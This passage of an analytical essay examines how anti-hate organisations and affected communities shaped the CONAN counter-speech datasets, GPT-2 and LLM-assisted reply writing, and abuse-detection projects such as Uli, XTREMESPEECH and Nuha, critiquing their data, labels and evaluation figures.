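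Some operators also complained that the platform missed hate that didn't use the listed hashtags. This problem had come up early, at the June 2018 focus group in Middlesbrough, where participants, especially people who had experienced anti-Muslim hate, asked whether the software could recognise sarcastic remarks about "cultural practices" or the "religion of peace". The final version still relied on lists of terms. To detect such remarks, the researchers would have needed a program trained on examples of them, and people who could recognise them well enough to label them.

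Other operators wanted to profile individual haters and follow them over time. Chung and colleagues refused, arguing that large-scale profiling is ethically questionable and that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids it. Di Nicola and colleagues, however, list monitoring specific hostile accounts as a possible extension, provided that it complies with the regulation and that developers consider the wider ethical problems. The "Hate speakers" view already partly allowed this, since an operator could click on an account and see how many tweets on the topic it had posted over time.

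The researchers were right to refuse to build such profiles, even though an organisation that deals with the same few abusers every week has good reason to want them. The platform can't distinguish hateful tweets from tweets denouncing hate, so it is a poor basis for the profiles.

### After the funding ended

The partners wanted others to use the platform too. *Hatemeter D19*, by Antonopoulos and Diba, is a manual for outside organisations, Muslim community leaders, journalists and police. Di Nicola and colleagues suggest extending the platform to antisemitism, homophobia and other kinds of hate by changing the search terms and collecting new replies.

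Fondazione Bruno Kessler lists the project as closed, and it is unclear whether any of the three organisations continued to use the platform. Chung and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the platform still needed a long-term test in operators' daily work. The French government had dissolved CCIF in December 2020. Ferret and colleagues had warned that live monitoring depended on Twitter's rules for access to its data, and Twitter ended free access in 2023.

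CONAN did not depend on Twitter or the platform. It remained available to researchers, who used it to train programs that write their own replies.

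## What happened when machines took over the writing?

CONAN's replies were good, but there were too few of them for the programs of the time. Just over 100 operators had written 4,078 replies, while another research team had collected about 41,000 by paying more than 900 anonymous workers. More sessions were hard to arrange because each required an agreement with one of the few organisations that train people for this work. The researchers in Trento therefore looked for ways to produce more replies with less of the operators' time.

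In *Generating Counter Narratives against Online Hate Speech*, Tekiroğlu, Chung and Guerini (2020) first compared replies from different writers. They drew 100 pairs from each of three collections and sorted the replies by type.

| Source of replies | Hostile | Only denounces | Denounces and adds an argument | Other arguments | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users | 50% | 16% | 0% | 34% | 3.16 |
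| Paid crowd | 0% | 76% | 10% | 14% | 4.83 |
| CONAN's operators | 0% | 10% | 9% | 81% | 2.72 |

Crowd workers typically told the writer that a slur was unacceptable and asked them not to use it again. Operators more often gave reasons, for example that most people who commit sexual assault are relatives, friends or partners of the victim.

The repetition rate starts from the share of word sequences that occur more than once:

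rate = different sequences that occur more than once / all different sequences

"Any evidence for this" and "any evidence for that" contain four different two-word sequences. Two of them, "any evidence" and "evidence for", occur twice, so the repetition rate is 2/4, or 50%. The published score is a percentage that combines the rates for sequences of several lengths, averaged over stretches of 1,000 words. Repetition matters because an operator who keeps posting the same argument loses credibility.

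The comparison probably exaggerates the value of training. The crowd answered real posts, many of them containing slurs, and people naturally respond to a slur by telling the writer off. The operators answered short invented claims, which people are more likely to answer with an argument. Still, this difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 14% and 81%.

### Machine drafts and human filters

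In the author-reviewer method of Tekiroğlu and colleagues, GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, writes and people check its output. The researchers trained one copy on 5,366 pairs from CONAN and another on 26,320 pairs from the crowd's collection. The copy trained on the operators' work was less repetitive, with a repetition rate of 3.23 against 5.89, and its replies differed more from its training data. It had about a fifth as many examples, so the operators' work made the model better, at least in variety.

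When the researchers gave GPT-2 a hateful message, it wrote a reply and then continued with new hateful messages and replies to them. The researchers kept about 2,700 of these extra pairs. GPT-2 wrote both the messages and the replies in these pairs, whereas for CONAN the organisations' trainers had chosen most of the hateful messages that operators answered.

Three people with no experience of counter-speech then scored the pairs from 0 (unsuitable) to 3 (extremely good), with two scores for each pair. A loose filter kept pairs if both scores were at least 1, and a strict filter kept them if both were at least 2. The researchers also trained a classifier to filter the pairs automatically.

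Finally, five operators from Stop Hate UK each reviewed 80 pairs, some filtered and some not. They approved good replies, corrected those that needed small changes, and discarded any that needed rewriting.

| Filter | Drafts that passed | Passed drafts that operators kept | Operator seconds per usable pair | Non-expert seconds per passed draft | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators write without drafts | – | – | 480 | – | 2.72 |
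| No filter | 100% | 45% | 76 | – | 3.56 |
| Loose | 33% | 54% | 72 | 215 | 4.31 |
| Classifier | 40% | 63% | 68 | – | 4.48 |
| Strict | 10% | 72% | 49 | 703 | 5.70 |

The 480 seconds come from CONAN's average of 8 minutes per reply, which is doubtful. Machine drafts therefore probably saved less time than the apparent drop from 480 to 76 seconds, though correcting a decent draft surely takes less time than writing a reply.

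The strict filter increased total labour. Non-experts took about 35 seconds per score, or 70 seconds for two. Only one draft in ten passed, so scoring took 703 seconds per passed draft. Operators then rejected 28% of those, which raised the non-expert time per usable pair to 703 / 0.72, or about 976 seconds. Adding the operator's 49 seconds makes about 17 minutes, more than twice as long as CONAN's operators took to write a reply themselves. Compared with no filter, the strict one saved an operator 27 seconds but took 16 minutes of non-experts' time. That is worthwhile only if an operator's time is about 36 times as valuable as a non-expert's.

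The strict filter also left the dullest replies, which were even more repetitive than those the crowd wrote itself. Two untrained people can easily agree that "This is not true" is acceptable, but they are less likely to agree on an unusual argument. The classifier was a better compromise because it needed no further human scoring once trained, but it saved operators only 8 seconds per pair.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-2 was so weak that at least one reviewer gave 62% of its pairs a score of 0. Current models produce far fewer unusable drafts, so there is less reason to pay people to remove them.

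### From writing to correcting

*Human-in-the-Loop for Data Collection* (Fanton, Bonaldi and colleagues, 2021) used a similar method to cover hatred of groups other than Muslims. Over about a month, 20 operators wrote 880 pairs. GPT-2, trained on these pairs, generated more, which three student interns corrected. The researchers then retrained the model on the enlarged collection and repeated the cycle. The result, Multi-target CONAN, has 5,003 pairs, of which operators wrote fewer than one in five.

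The interns trained for two weeks, reading organisations' guidelines and all 880 original pairs and discussing their practice edits with an experienced operator. They caught some errors that could have hurt the people the replies were meant to defend. For the claim that Jews were responsible for the attacks of 11 September 2001, GPT-2 had generated a reply saying that Muslims had committed them. In the corrected version, the attackers are "al Qaeda extremists".

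Over four rounds, the share of drafts that the interns discarded fell from 63% to 39%, but the repetition rate rose from 3.75 to 7.96. The program also wrote increasingly about Muslims, who were the subject of more than half of the new pairs by the fourth round, while pairs about Jews, migrants and disabled people became rarer. The researchers reduced both problems in four further batches, for instance by telling the program which group to write about. The operators had also written about Roma and overweight people, but neither group has its own category in the finished collection, and a Roma organisation with a say in the project would probably have objected to that.

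GPT-2 also made up facts. One reply put the number of Muslims in the UK at almost 17 million, when the real figure was about 3 million. In *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Counter Narrative Generation for Hate Speech*, Chung, Tekiroğlu and Guerini (2021) tried to prevent such errors by searching news and Wikipedia articles for relevant sentences and giving these to the program. Ideally, operators would have recorded their sources while writing, but the researchers thought that this could take months and that trained operators were too hard to find, so they matched CONAN's existing replies with sentences automatically. For a test set, they asked one operator to write 194 new replies from sentences the researchers supplied.

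Three operators from Stop Hate UK scored six programs' replies to these 194 messages, a total of 1,164 replies. For anti-Muslim messages, the best program averaged 3.02 out of 5 for suitability, compared with 2.67 for GPT-2 without the extra sentences. Another program mostly copied the sentences it received. It did best on the automatic measures, which compare a program's wording with the operator's, but the Stop Hate UK operators gave it less than 2 out of 5 for suitability and rated it the least suitable of the six for anti-Muslim messages. The researchers had noticed the copying, but a team that relied only on the automatic scores would have chosen this program.

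People who post hate often answer back, so *Human-Machine Collaboration Approaches to Build a Dialogue Dataset for Hate Speech Countering* (Bonaldi, Dellantonio and colleagues, 2022) introduced DialoCONAN, a collection of longer exchanges. Two operators with over ten years' experience wrote 222 invented dialogues. The researchers produced the rest by joining pairs from Multi-target CONAN, rewording dialogues or generating new ones, and three interns corrected them. In the joined dialogues, the interns were supposed to leave the replies alone and edit the next hateful message so that it followed on, which makes the person posting hate more responsive to the replies than many real ones are.

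Researchers took over the writing for the 2025 collection, ML-MTCONAN-KN. *The First Workshop on Multilingual Counterspeech Generation at COLING 2025* (Bonaldi, 2025) presented it as part of a shared task, in which research teams tackle the same problem with the same data. According to *CODEOFCONDUCT at Multilingual Counterspeech Generation* (2025), an entry in that task, the organisers took the hate messages from Multi-target CONAN and wrote new replies themselves. They also supplied five sentences of background information with each pair of message and reply. Dinkar and colleagues list academics and translators among the contributors, but nobody from an anti-hate organisation.

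| Collection | Size | Groups attacked | Who wrote it | Who corrected or judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-target CONAN (2021) | 5,003 pairs in English | Muslims, migrants, women, LGBT+ people, Jews, people of colour, disabled people, others | 20 operators wrote 880 pairs; GPT-2 drafted the rest | Three student interns corrected the drafts |
| Knowledge-grounded CONAN (2021) | 194 test pairs in English | Muslims, women, Jews, and targets of racism and homophobia | One operator wrote the replies | Three operators judged the programs' replies |
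| DialoCONAN (2022) | Over 3,000 dialogues in English | LGBT+ people, migrants, Muslims, Jews, people of colour, women | Two operators wrote 222 dialogues; programs assembled, reworded or generated the rest | Three student interns corrected the drafts |
| ML-MTCONAN-KN (2025) | 596 pairs in each of four languages: Basque, English, Italian and Spanish | Same six groups as DialoCONAN | The organisers wrote the replies | Translators corrected machine translations |

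*Deconstructing Stereotypes* (2026) also uses the organisers' replies as the reference for evaluating machine-generated ones, with 496 of the pairs in each of three languages. A program could score lower for answering more like an operator and less like an academic.

Other researchers reused the operators' words in new languages. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity describe CONAN-EUS, a Basque and Spanish version of the English part of CONAN, which three native translators made by correcting Google's machine translations. About 42% of the English pairs were already translations from French and Italian, so a French operator's argument about secularism may have reached Basque through English, and it may make little sense to someone who lives under Spanish law.

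The descriptions of these collections can obscure such changes. Fanton and colleagues call Multi-target CONAN "expert-based", although interns corrected most of it. Dinkar and colleagues found that researchers in this field use "expert" for staff of anti-hate organisations, for professional translators and for computer scientists. Anyone who wants data from people who answer hate for a living therefore has to check who the experts were.

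### Assisted writing in 2026

Large language models can write a fluent reply from a page of instructions, so they no longer need thousands of examples for this task. Fanton and colleagues had argued that programs should only suggest replies and leave the final decision to an operator. Two studies from 2026 tested this kind of assistance, one with professionals and one with ordinary users. Both used models that were already dated, so newer models might need less correction.

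In *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation*, Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini (2026) worked with 12 operators from anti-hate organisations and 11 fact-checkers. The researchers wrote 108 messages that combined a false or misleading claim with a stereotype about one of six groups. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, drafted three replies to each message. One draft followed guidelines for answering hate and drew on NGO reports, another followed fact-checkers' rules and drew on their articles, and the third combined both. Each of the 324 drafts went to one professional, who checked it against the sources and edited it if necessary.

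The professionals left 40% of the drafts unchanged. Operators changed 73% of the drafts that followed the guidelines for answering hate, while fact-checkers changed 45% of those that followed their own rules. The operators often deleted the words "important" and "recognize", because the model kept writing "it's important to recognize". Their edits reduced the repetition rate of these drafts from 7.27 to 5.50, which is still about twice the rate for CONAN's operators.

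The editing took 44 hours, or about 8 minutes per reply. CONAN's operators averaged the same time starting from an empty form. The tasks are hard to compare, since the professionals in 2026 also had to verify facts and mark the supporting passages. Nobody in the 2026 study wrote replies without a draft, so it provides no evidence that the model saved time. Preparing the guidelines, documents and messages took another five person-months, or roughly 800 working hours, so most of the human work had moved from operators to researchers.

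Six volunteers with graduate-level training then compared original drafts with heavily edited versions. They thought the edited version followed the guidelines better in 68 of 99 comparisons and sounded more natural in 63. But they often disagreed, and their agreement on naturalness was no better than chance. Members of the public also rated all the edited replies, and those based on the combined guidelines did best overall. These raters answered as bystanders, so their scores don't measure what Muslims, migrants or disabled people thought of replies written in their defence.

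Schmidt and Koch (2026), in *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech*, tested a tool for people without training. The user pastes a hateful comment into a browser extension, adds their own ideas, and states whether they are the target, a member of the targeted group or an ally. The tool finds five similar pairs in Multi-target CONAN and sends everything to Meta's Llama 3.3 model, which writes three suggestions that the user can edit.

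Ten people answered three messages without help and then the same messages with the tool. Their average time rose from 2.52 to 3.88 minutes. They rated each other's assisted replies higher, especially for empathy, which rose from 3.11 to 3.98 out of 5. But the raters agreed very little, and people may write better replies the second time they see a message. Most of the participants had never written counter-speech before, yet without the tool they needed less than a third of the 8 minutes that researchers had used as the baseline for operators. Operators may take more care, but this is another reason to think the baseline was too high.

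The tool's prompt ranked its built-in guidelines above what the user wrote, and ranked the examples from Multi-target CONAN last. One guideline required empathy, and participants who asked for a sarcastic or judgemental reply often didn't get one. One of them objected to suggestions such as "I understand where you're coming from" because it wasn't true. Some members of targeted groups found such empathy towards the writer of the hate speech fake or even hurtful, but another participant welcomed a gentler tone and worried that their own angry replies reflected badly on their group.

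### Do guidelines in a prompt count as participation?

To generate replies to hate speech, Martone and colleagues told the model that it was an NGO operator and gave it a short version of guidelines by Get the Trolls Out, a counter-speech campaign. The model was supposed to avoid labels such as "racist", support the people under attack, and "empathize with underlying fears or anxieties" behind the hateful message.

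Writing the prompt could, in one respect, give an organisation more influence than contributing to CONAN did. An operator who wrote 37 of CONAN's replies contributed less than 1% of the originals, while a single sentence in a prompt can affect every reply the program writes. If the organisation doesn't like the results, it can reword the sentence and try again the same afternoon, without collecting new data or retraining anything.

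But an organisation can do this only if it has access to the prompt and the developers let it make changes. Anyone can copy published guidelines without telling the people who wrote them. That falls below "consult" on Delgado and colleagues' scale, because nobody has asked the organisation for its views. The professionals in the 2026 study did participate, by approving the guidelines before they began and helping to write the combined version, which comes closer to "collaborate". They would have participated just as much if the researchers had printed the guidelines as a leaflet.

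Guidelines also leave out much of what operators know. Operators changed nearly three quarters of the drafts that were supposed to follow the guidelines for their own work, and they removed stock phrases that the guidelines didn't cover. Some changes may have been needed because the reports behind these drafts were repetitive, but the operators were also applying standards that weren't in the prompt.

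Suppose a program with the empathy rule answers the comment about three headscarves at one school. It might begin, "I understand that changes at a school can be worrying." An experienced operator might think this is a good way to calm things down, but the head teacher might well read it as agreeing that her headscarf is something to worry about. If her association could delete the rule, it would help decide how the program defends her. The tool that Schmidt and Koch tested would let her state that she was the target and explain what she wanted to say, but the rule would still take priority.

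## What changes when affected people define the abuse to be detected?

What a detection program finds depends on how it defines abuse. The Hatemeter platform used only a list of search terms instead of a definition, and it missed sarcasm and every attack that didn't contain a listed term. Several later projects asked people who receive or fight abuse what a program should detect.

One of the best documented examples is Uli, a browser extension that hides gendered abuse from its user on Twitter. Two Indian organisations developed it: Tattle, a group of technologists and researchers, and the Centre for Internet and Society, a research institute. *The Uli Dataset* (Arora, Jinadoss et al., 2023) describes how activists helped define the abuse and then labelled the tweets.

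### A filter on the reader's own screen

Between July and October 2021, the team held interviews and focus groups with over 30 activists and researchers who worked on gender and minority rights in South Asia. The participants were willing to let the program hide too much, at least for hate speech. They also wanted it to catch abuse that stayed online because it broke none of the platform's rules.

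Both preferences make sense for a filter that runs on the user's side. When Uli wrongly hides a post, only one reader misses it, whereas a post that Twitter wrongly removes is gone for everyone. A woman who receives dozens of insults a day may find it worth missing some harmless posts to avoid them.

But participants didn't want everything rude to disappear. They often responded to abuse with jokes, memes, counter-speech and messages of support to friends, and Tattle's *Making of Uli* (2021) concludes that the tool should leave such posts alone. This is hard to do, because a post that mocks a sexist remark often repeats it.

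The activists also supplied slurs and offensive phrases for the team to search for. Some argued that Indian English is a language of its own because it mixes in words from other Indian languages, so the team built separate collections for Hindi, Tamil and Indian English. Participants also said that much of the abuse came as images and videos, but the dataset covers only text.

### How one label became two

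Four researchers on the team, all of marginalised genders (women, or people whose gender identity puts them at similar risk), wrote the instructions for annotators. They began with a detailed list that included transphobia, body shaming, threats and sarcasm. Over three months of labelling they reduced it to two questions: whether a post was gendered abuse, and whether its language was explicit or aggressive. They shortened it because the annotators would be activists with other work to do, and a long list would have taken them too long.

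New annotators trained in pairs. Both members labelled the same hundred posts and then discussed their disagreements, and they repeated this two or three times. Some disagreements came from misreading the instructions. Others arose because the team had removed usernames from the tweets, so the annotators couldn't see whom the writer was addressing and made different assumptions about the situation.

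The team therefore split the question about gendered abuse in two. Annotators now answered three questions:

- Is the post gendered abuse when it is not directed at a person of marginalised gender?
- Is the post gendered abuse when it is directed at such a person?
- Is the post explicit or aggressive?

Suppose someone answers a post about water prices with "Nobody asked you, idiot. Go away." If the recipient is a man, the reply is rude but has nothing to do with gender, so the answer to the first question is no. If the recipient is a woman, the answer is yes, because the annotators regarded hateful attacks on women as gendered abuse even when the words were not gendered. The word "idiot" also makes the post aggressive. "Women should leave politics to people who understand it" is gendered abuse whoever receives it, but its language is not aggressive.

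The comment about three headscarves at one school isn't aggressive either. If the writer sent it to the head teacher, it would probably count as gendered abuse, because it attacks a woman through her religion. Annotators would no longer have to choose between religion and gender, but their answers still wouldn't show that the comment is about Muslims.

The paper's final list of questions appears to swap the explanations of the two questions about gendered abuse. It puts openly misogynistic posts under "directed" and posts that are abusive only because of who receives them under "not directed". The annotators' answers suggest that this is a mistake in the paper and that they worked with the original meaning. Under the swapped explanations, hardly any post could get a yes to both questions, since it would have to be both gendered and not gendered in itself, but annotators answered yes to both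 thousands of times. One Hindi annotator answered yes to both for 430 posts, only to "directed" for 1,151, and only to "not directed" for 2. A few of the others were less consistent, so the wording may have confused them.

For 6,058 posts, about a quarter of the total, at least one annotator answered the two questions differently. In Hindi the share was 40%. With a single question, the label on each of these posts would have depended on who the annotator imagined reading it.

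### What the annotators saw and how far they agreed

The team collected about 1.3 million tweets from 2018 to 2021 by searching for the activists' slurs, gathering tweets from accounts known for abuse, and adding replies to influential women. Most were still harmless, and the budget covered only about 8,000 tweets per language.

To find enough abuse, the team scored each tweet using existing models trained on other researchers' data to recognise hate speech, misogyny or offensive language. It averaged the models' scores, which ran from 0 to 1, and drew a fixed number of tweets from each score band. For English and Hindi, half of the sample scored between about 0.3 and 0.7, where the models' predictions were uncertain or conflicting. Only 400 of the 8,000 tweets came from the lowest band, up to 0.1.

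This gave the annotators many difficult cases, but it also let older definitions of abuse influence the data. Politely worded sexism that no existing model recognised would have fallen into the lowest band, where annotators were least likely to see it, yet participants had specifically asked the team to catch abuse that other systems miss.

Twenty annotators began the work and sixteen finished it, six in Hindi and five each in English and Tamil. They were women or LGBTQIA+ people who had faced abuse or worked against it. At least a third identified as Muslim or as Dalit, a member of the castes at the bottom of the Hindu hierarchy. Most lived in large cities. The team paid them per post and let them stop at any time. Arora and colleagues note that there is little guidance on fair pay for such experts. All but one of the annotators, who asked to remain anonymous, are co-authors of the paper,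 unlike CONAN's operators.

The finished dataset has 7,638 posts in English, 7,714 in Hindi and 7,914 in Tamil. About 80% of them have labels from only one person. For the rest, the team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle any number of annotators and missing answers:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The team then trained classifiers on the posts with one annotator and tested them on the others, using the majority's answer as correct. It scored them with F1, which combines precision and recall:

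F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Each published score is the average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no". The table shows scores for XLM-T, the better of two models. Its developers had already trained it on Twitter posts.

| Question | English | Hindi | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreement (alpha)** | | | |
| Gendered abuse when not directed at a person of marginalised gender | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
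| Gendered abuse when directed at such a person | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Explicit or aggressive | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| **Classifier (F1)** | | | |
| Gendered abuse when not directed at a person of marginalised gender | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Gendered abuse when directed at such a person | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Explicit or aggressive | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

In all three languages, annotators agreed least about posts directed at a person of marginalised gender. Annotators learned from the new question who was receiving the post, but not whether the writer was a stranger or a friend, or what the two had been discussing. Almost any rude remark could qualify, so each annotator had to decide which remarks counted. Arora and colleagues don't report agreement on the original question in the full group, so it is unclear whether splitting it reduced disagreement, but it did reveal one source of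 disagreement.

The F1 scores are respectable, but they don't reflect what participants asked for. For example, a strict filter might hide 90 of 100 abusive tweets along with 60 harmless ones, for a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.9. A cautious filter might hide only 60 of the same abusive tweets and about 7 harmless ones, for a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6. Both have an F1 of 0.72 for abuse, but people who accept over-blocking would choose the strict filter. The team could have reported recall separately or used a variant of F1 that gives recall more weight.

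The majority vote also hides individual judgements in the test. However, the team released every annotator's answers, so other developers can count a post as abusive if even one annotator judged it so. They could not easily recover those judgements from a finished model. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that three later fixes failed to restore accuracy on disputed posts in another dataset.

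The classifier learned the activists' definition moderately well. Nobody trained the same classifier on outsiders' labels for comparison, so the scores don't show whether the activists' definition made it more accurate.

### What became of Uli

The classifier turned out to be a small part of the tool. Tattle's January 2022 newsletter, *Making of Uli*, reports a data scientist's warning that getting "a good model performance is a real nightmare" with such detailed labels. The team expected the features that didn't use machine learning to sustain the extension in the meantime.

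When Uli launched in 2022, its main feature compared the words on the screen with the activists' list of slurs. It also caught misspellings by counting how many letters had to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one word into the other. Both checks ran in the user's browser. According to Tattle's *Privacy Preserving Features of Uli* (2022), the classifier ran on Tattle's server, so users had to switch it on and let the extension send tweets there.

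A year later, the team disabled the feature that hid whole tweets, for which the activists had labelled the data, to save staff time and computing resources. It also extended slur blurring from Twitter to all websites. Tattle's *Making of Uli* (2023) explains that the original features didn't fit the way people used social media. Most used phone apps, which a browser extension can't change. The team had also designed "a little bit for many people's needs, but not perfectly for anybody's", without realising how much the people consulted in 2021 differed. Some mainly posted, some documented abuse and others mainly read.

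It then began working closely with four feminist and queer organisations, two of them media outlets that attract abuse for what they publish. Contributors added information to the slur list, such as how severe a word is and whether the group it insults has reclaimed it. Dharini Priscilla, one of the Tamil annotators, explains in Tattle's *Context Matters* (2024) that many Tamil slurs change from one city to the next. Users can add words to a private block list, contribute new slurs for everyone, or ask Tattle to remove a word. They can also hover over a slur to read about its meaning, according to Kaustubha's *Tech Developments on Uli-2025* (2025).

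The team had released all its data for free. After platforms cut their safety teams in 2022, it argued that platforms should pay to use the lists in moderation, and it began to study how to share any revenue with contributors. The licence on the labelled tweets, however, allows anyone, including platforms, to use them for free.

Few people seem to have installed the extension. Its page in Google's Chrome store, Tattle's *uli*, showed 54 users in the first half of 2025. The team has reached many more through workshops, where students discuss slurs they encountered and learn how to report abuse. According to Tattle's *What is Uli* (2026), over 500 people took part within six months, and the team was redesigning the website and working on better access from phones. By then the activists' vocabulary was probably more useful for teaching than for filtering.

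### Fact-checkers as go-betweens

AI4Dignity, a project at LMU Munich in 2021 and 2022, tried to involve communities in four countries. It worked through 13 independent fact-checkers: three in Brazil, four each in Germany and India, and two in Kenya. They collected and labelled 20,297 passages for the XTREMESPEECH dataset. *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues, 2022) presents this as giving affected communities control over the data.

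The researchers chose fact-checkers because they regularly come across abuse and know its local context. Some of the fact-checkers were immigrants, LGBTQI+ people or members of targeted castes or ethnic groups, but this was not a condition for taking part (Udupa, Maronikolakis and Wisiorek, 2023, *Ethical scaling for content moderation*).

The fact-checkers had the most freedom in choosing material. They decided which platforms to search and entered passages into an online form, rather than labelling posts that researchers had found. The Brazilian team used WhatsApp groups, which outsiders can't search by keyword. The project paid €1.50 for each new passage, or about €30,000 for the whole collection, and €1 for each passage a fact-checker relabelled.

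The project's term "extreme speech" is broader than most definitions of hate speech. It covers any language that goes beyond local norms of civility, and the researchers divided it into three classes:

| Class | Meaning | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | Insults a group, or attacks politicians, the media or the state | 13,031 |
| Exclusionary | Calls for or implies the exclusion of a vulnerable group | 4,901 |
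| Dangerous | Has a reasonable chance of triggering harm against a group | 2,365 |

The fact-checkers had asked for finer distinctions, but the computer scientists wanted fewer classes, because a model learns better when it has more examples of each. They compromised on the three-way scheme. Uli's team had also simplified its labels, but to save the annotators time.

The fact-checkers had more success in changing the list of targeted groups. Those in Brazil asked the researchers to add women. Those in Kenya said the label "ethnic minorities" did not fit the Kikuyu and Kalenjin, two large groups that were then in power and at the centre of much of the country's abuse. The researchers added "large ethnic groups" and had the affected passages relabelled. Women make up 42% of the targets in the Brazilian data, and large ethnic groups make up 45% in the Kenyan data. Together, the two categories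 account for about a quarter of all targets in the dataset. German fact-checkers pointed out that refugees face more hostility than other immigrants, but the published list has no separate category for them.

Researchers still settled many of the hard cases. The longer *Ethical Scaling for Content Moderation* reports that an Indian fact-checker asked whether right-wingers count as a minority in Kerala, a state where they are few and communists often attack them online. The researchers immediately answered no. They had also decided that attacks on politicians could only be labeled derogatory, to protect political debate. A Kenyan fact-checker objected that an insult to a politician often targets their whole ethnic group. The researchers then advised the team to label such passages as exclusionary and to name the group.

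### Why the fact-checkers disagreed

A second fact-checker from the same country relabelled about half of the passages without seeing the first label. The two agreed on 78% of derogatory passages, 40% of exclusionary ones and 19% of dangerous ones. Alpha was 0.24. The task was harder than Uli's in one respect, because every passage was extreme and annotators had to judge only the degree.

The definition of "dangerous" made this worse by requiring, among other things, that the speaker have a high degree of influence over the audience. For data protection reasons, the researchers had told the fact-checkers not to record who had posted a passage, so the second annotator in particular had little information about the speaker. German fact-checkers said they used the label cautiously because they often knew too little about the speaker. They applied it to 16 of 4,999 passages, compared with 1,361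 of 5,008 in India. Maronikolakis and colleagues attribute the low German figure to stricter laws on speech, but the fact-checkers' caution could explain much of it.

The project's publications differ on what should happen to exclusionary speech. Maronikolakis and colleagues write that it requires removal in most cases, while Udupa and colleagues recommend "possible removal". The longer paper gives the example of demotion, which makes a post less visible. So a fact-checker choosing this label couldn't be sure whether the label meant deleting the post.

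A model trained on data from all four countries scored 85 out of 100 for derogatory passages, 55 for exclusionary ones and 50 for dangerous ones. The paper calls these F1 scores, but they are probably recall, because it reports a score of 100 on the derogatory class for a program that labels every passage derogatory. Such a program would find every derogatory passage, but its F1 score would be below 100 because many of its labels would be wrong.

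Models also did badly on passages from countries missing from their training data. On exclusionary passages from India, a model trained on English passages from India scored 69, while one trained on English passages from Kenya scored 4. This supports the activists who wanted Uli to treat Indian English separately. However, the test set was small, and fact-checkers in the two countries may have applied the label differently.

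XTREMESPEECH contains no harmless posts. The fact-checkers collected posts from their own networks, and finding and labelling ordinary ones too would have taken too much time and money. A program trained only on this data can't distinguish abuse from ordinary conversation, so it would need another program to find suspicious posts first.

The collection is more useful for finding what existing tools miss. Udupa and colleagues ran nearly 18,000 passages through Perspective API, the commercial scoring service. It gave a toxicity score of 0.09 out of 1 to an Indian post that began "We are 80%, you are 18%" and warned the minority what would happen if the majority hit back. English passages that Kenyan fact-checkers had labelled exclusionary averaged only 0.21 for "identity attack", while German-language ones averaged 0.80. Because every passage was extreme, the test can reveal missed abuse but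 can't measure false alarms, so a service that gave every post the top score would have appeared to make no mistakes.

### When false alarms are the greater danger

In 2025 four organisations built a detector for Egyptian Arabic as part of Nuha, a project that began with a pilot in Jordan. Tadwein, an Egyptian feminist organisation, developed the concept with KVINFO, a Danish gender-equality organisation. The Jordan Open Source Association (JOSA) built the model, and International Media Support, which supports journalists, was the fourth partner. KVINFO's *Preventing Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence in Egypt* (2026) describes how they divided the work.

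Tadwein worried more about false alarms than Uli's participants had. It advised the developers on how to tell gendered violence from legitimate speech, because the Egyptian state has a history of surveillance and of prosecuting marginalised people. A detector that flags too much could give officials an excuse to pursue a woman who swears in a video. Nuha also has a different purpose from Uli. Researchers, journalists and campaigners upload collections of public comments to the Nuha website and look for patterns, so a false alarm can end up in a published report. The developers kept data collection partly manual, which makes the tool harder to use for constant monitoring.

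Tadwein selected 75 people, initiatives and pages to monitor, and JOSA and its annotators added over 75 more. Egyptian Arabic speakers then labelled each of about 50,000 comments twice. Tadwein pointed out ambiguous passages in the methodology, but JOSA remained responsible for it. On Delgado and colleagues' scale, Tadwein collaborated on the definition but had only an advisory role in the method.

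The model reached an F1 of 82.0% for the main categories and 77.8% for the finer ones. Neither figure measures how often the model flags legitimate speech, which was Tadwein's main concern. Precision would be more informative here, as recall would be for Uli.

The earlier Jordanian model addresses sarcasm, a problem that people had raised about Hatemeter. JOSA had seen people use sarcasm to get misogyny past automated moderation. JOSA's model page, *nuha-ajp-trinary*, describes a separate class for hate speech that uses irony or sarcasm. A researcher can therefore study such comments separately from direct attacks, or exclude them if the model gets too many wrong.

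| | Uli | XTREMESPEECH | Nuha in Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | The team drafted it; activists broadened it, and their disagreements changed it | Researchers proposed it; fact-checkers changed the target groups | Tadwein developed it with KVINFO |
| Source of posts | Activists' slurs and selected accounts, sampled with existing models | Fact-checkers' own choice | Accounts that Tadwein, JOSA and annotators chose |
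| Labels | Three yes-or-no questions | Three degrees of severity, plus targets | Main categories with finer subcategories |
| Preferred error | Hiding too much on one person's screen | Leaving up attacks on politicians, media and the state | Missing some abuse rather than flagging legitimate speech |

These preferences may differ even when people agree on what counts as abuse. An Egyptian activist could reasonably want a strict filter on her own phone and a cautious detector in a tool that others might use against her. Developers would miss this if they asked a community only what counts as abuse. They also need to ask what should happen to a flagged post and who will see the results.

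A community's definition of abuse also needs updating. In 2026 the technology organisation Meedan was developing classifiers for gender-based violence in Swahili, Levantine Arabic and African French with JOSA and two African partners. Meedan's *Tracking gender-based violence in the Larger World* (2026) gives the example of Sheng, a Kenyan mix of Swahili, English and other languages in which people invent new expressions almost daily. To make a classifier detect a new insult, developers generally have to collect examples, have people label them and retrain the model. A Uli user can add the word to her block list without anyone else's agreement, and it disappears from her screen. She has more control over this simple feature than the annotators had over the classifier, but a word list would not hide the comment about the three headscarves.

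## How differently do members of a targeted group label posts?

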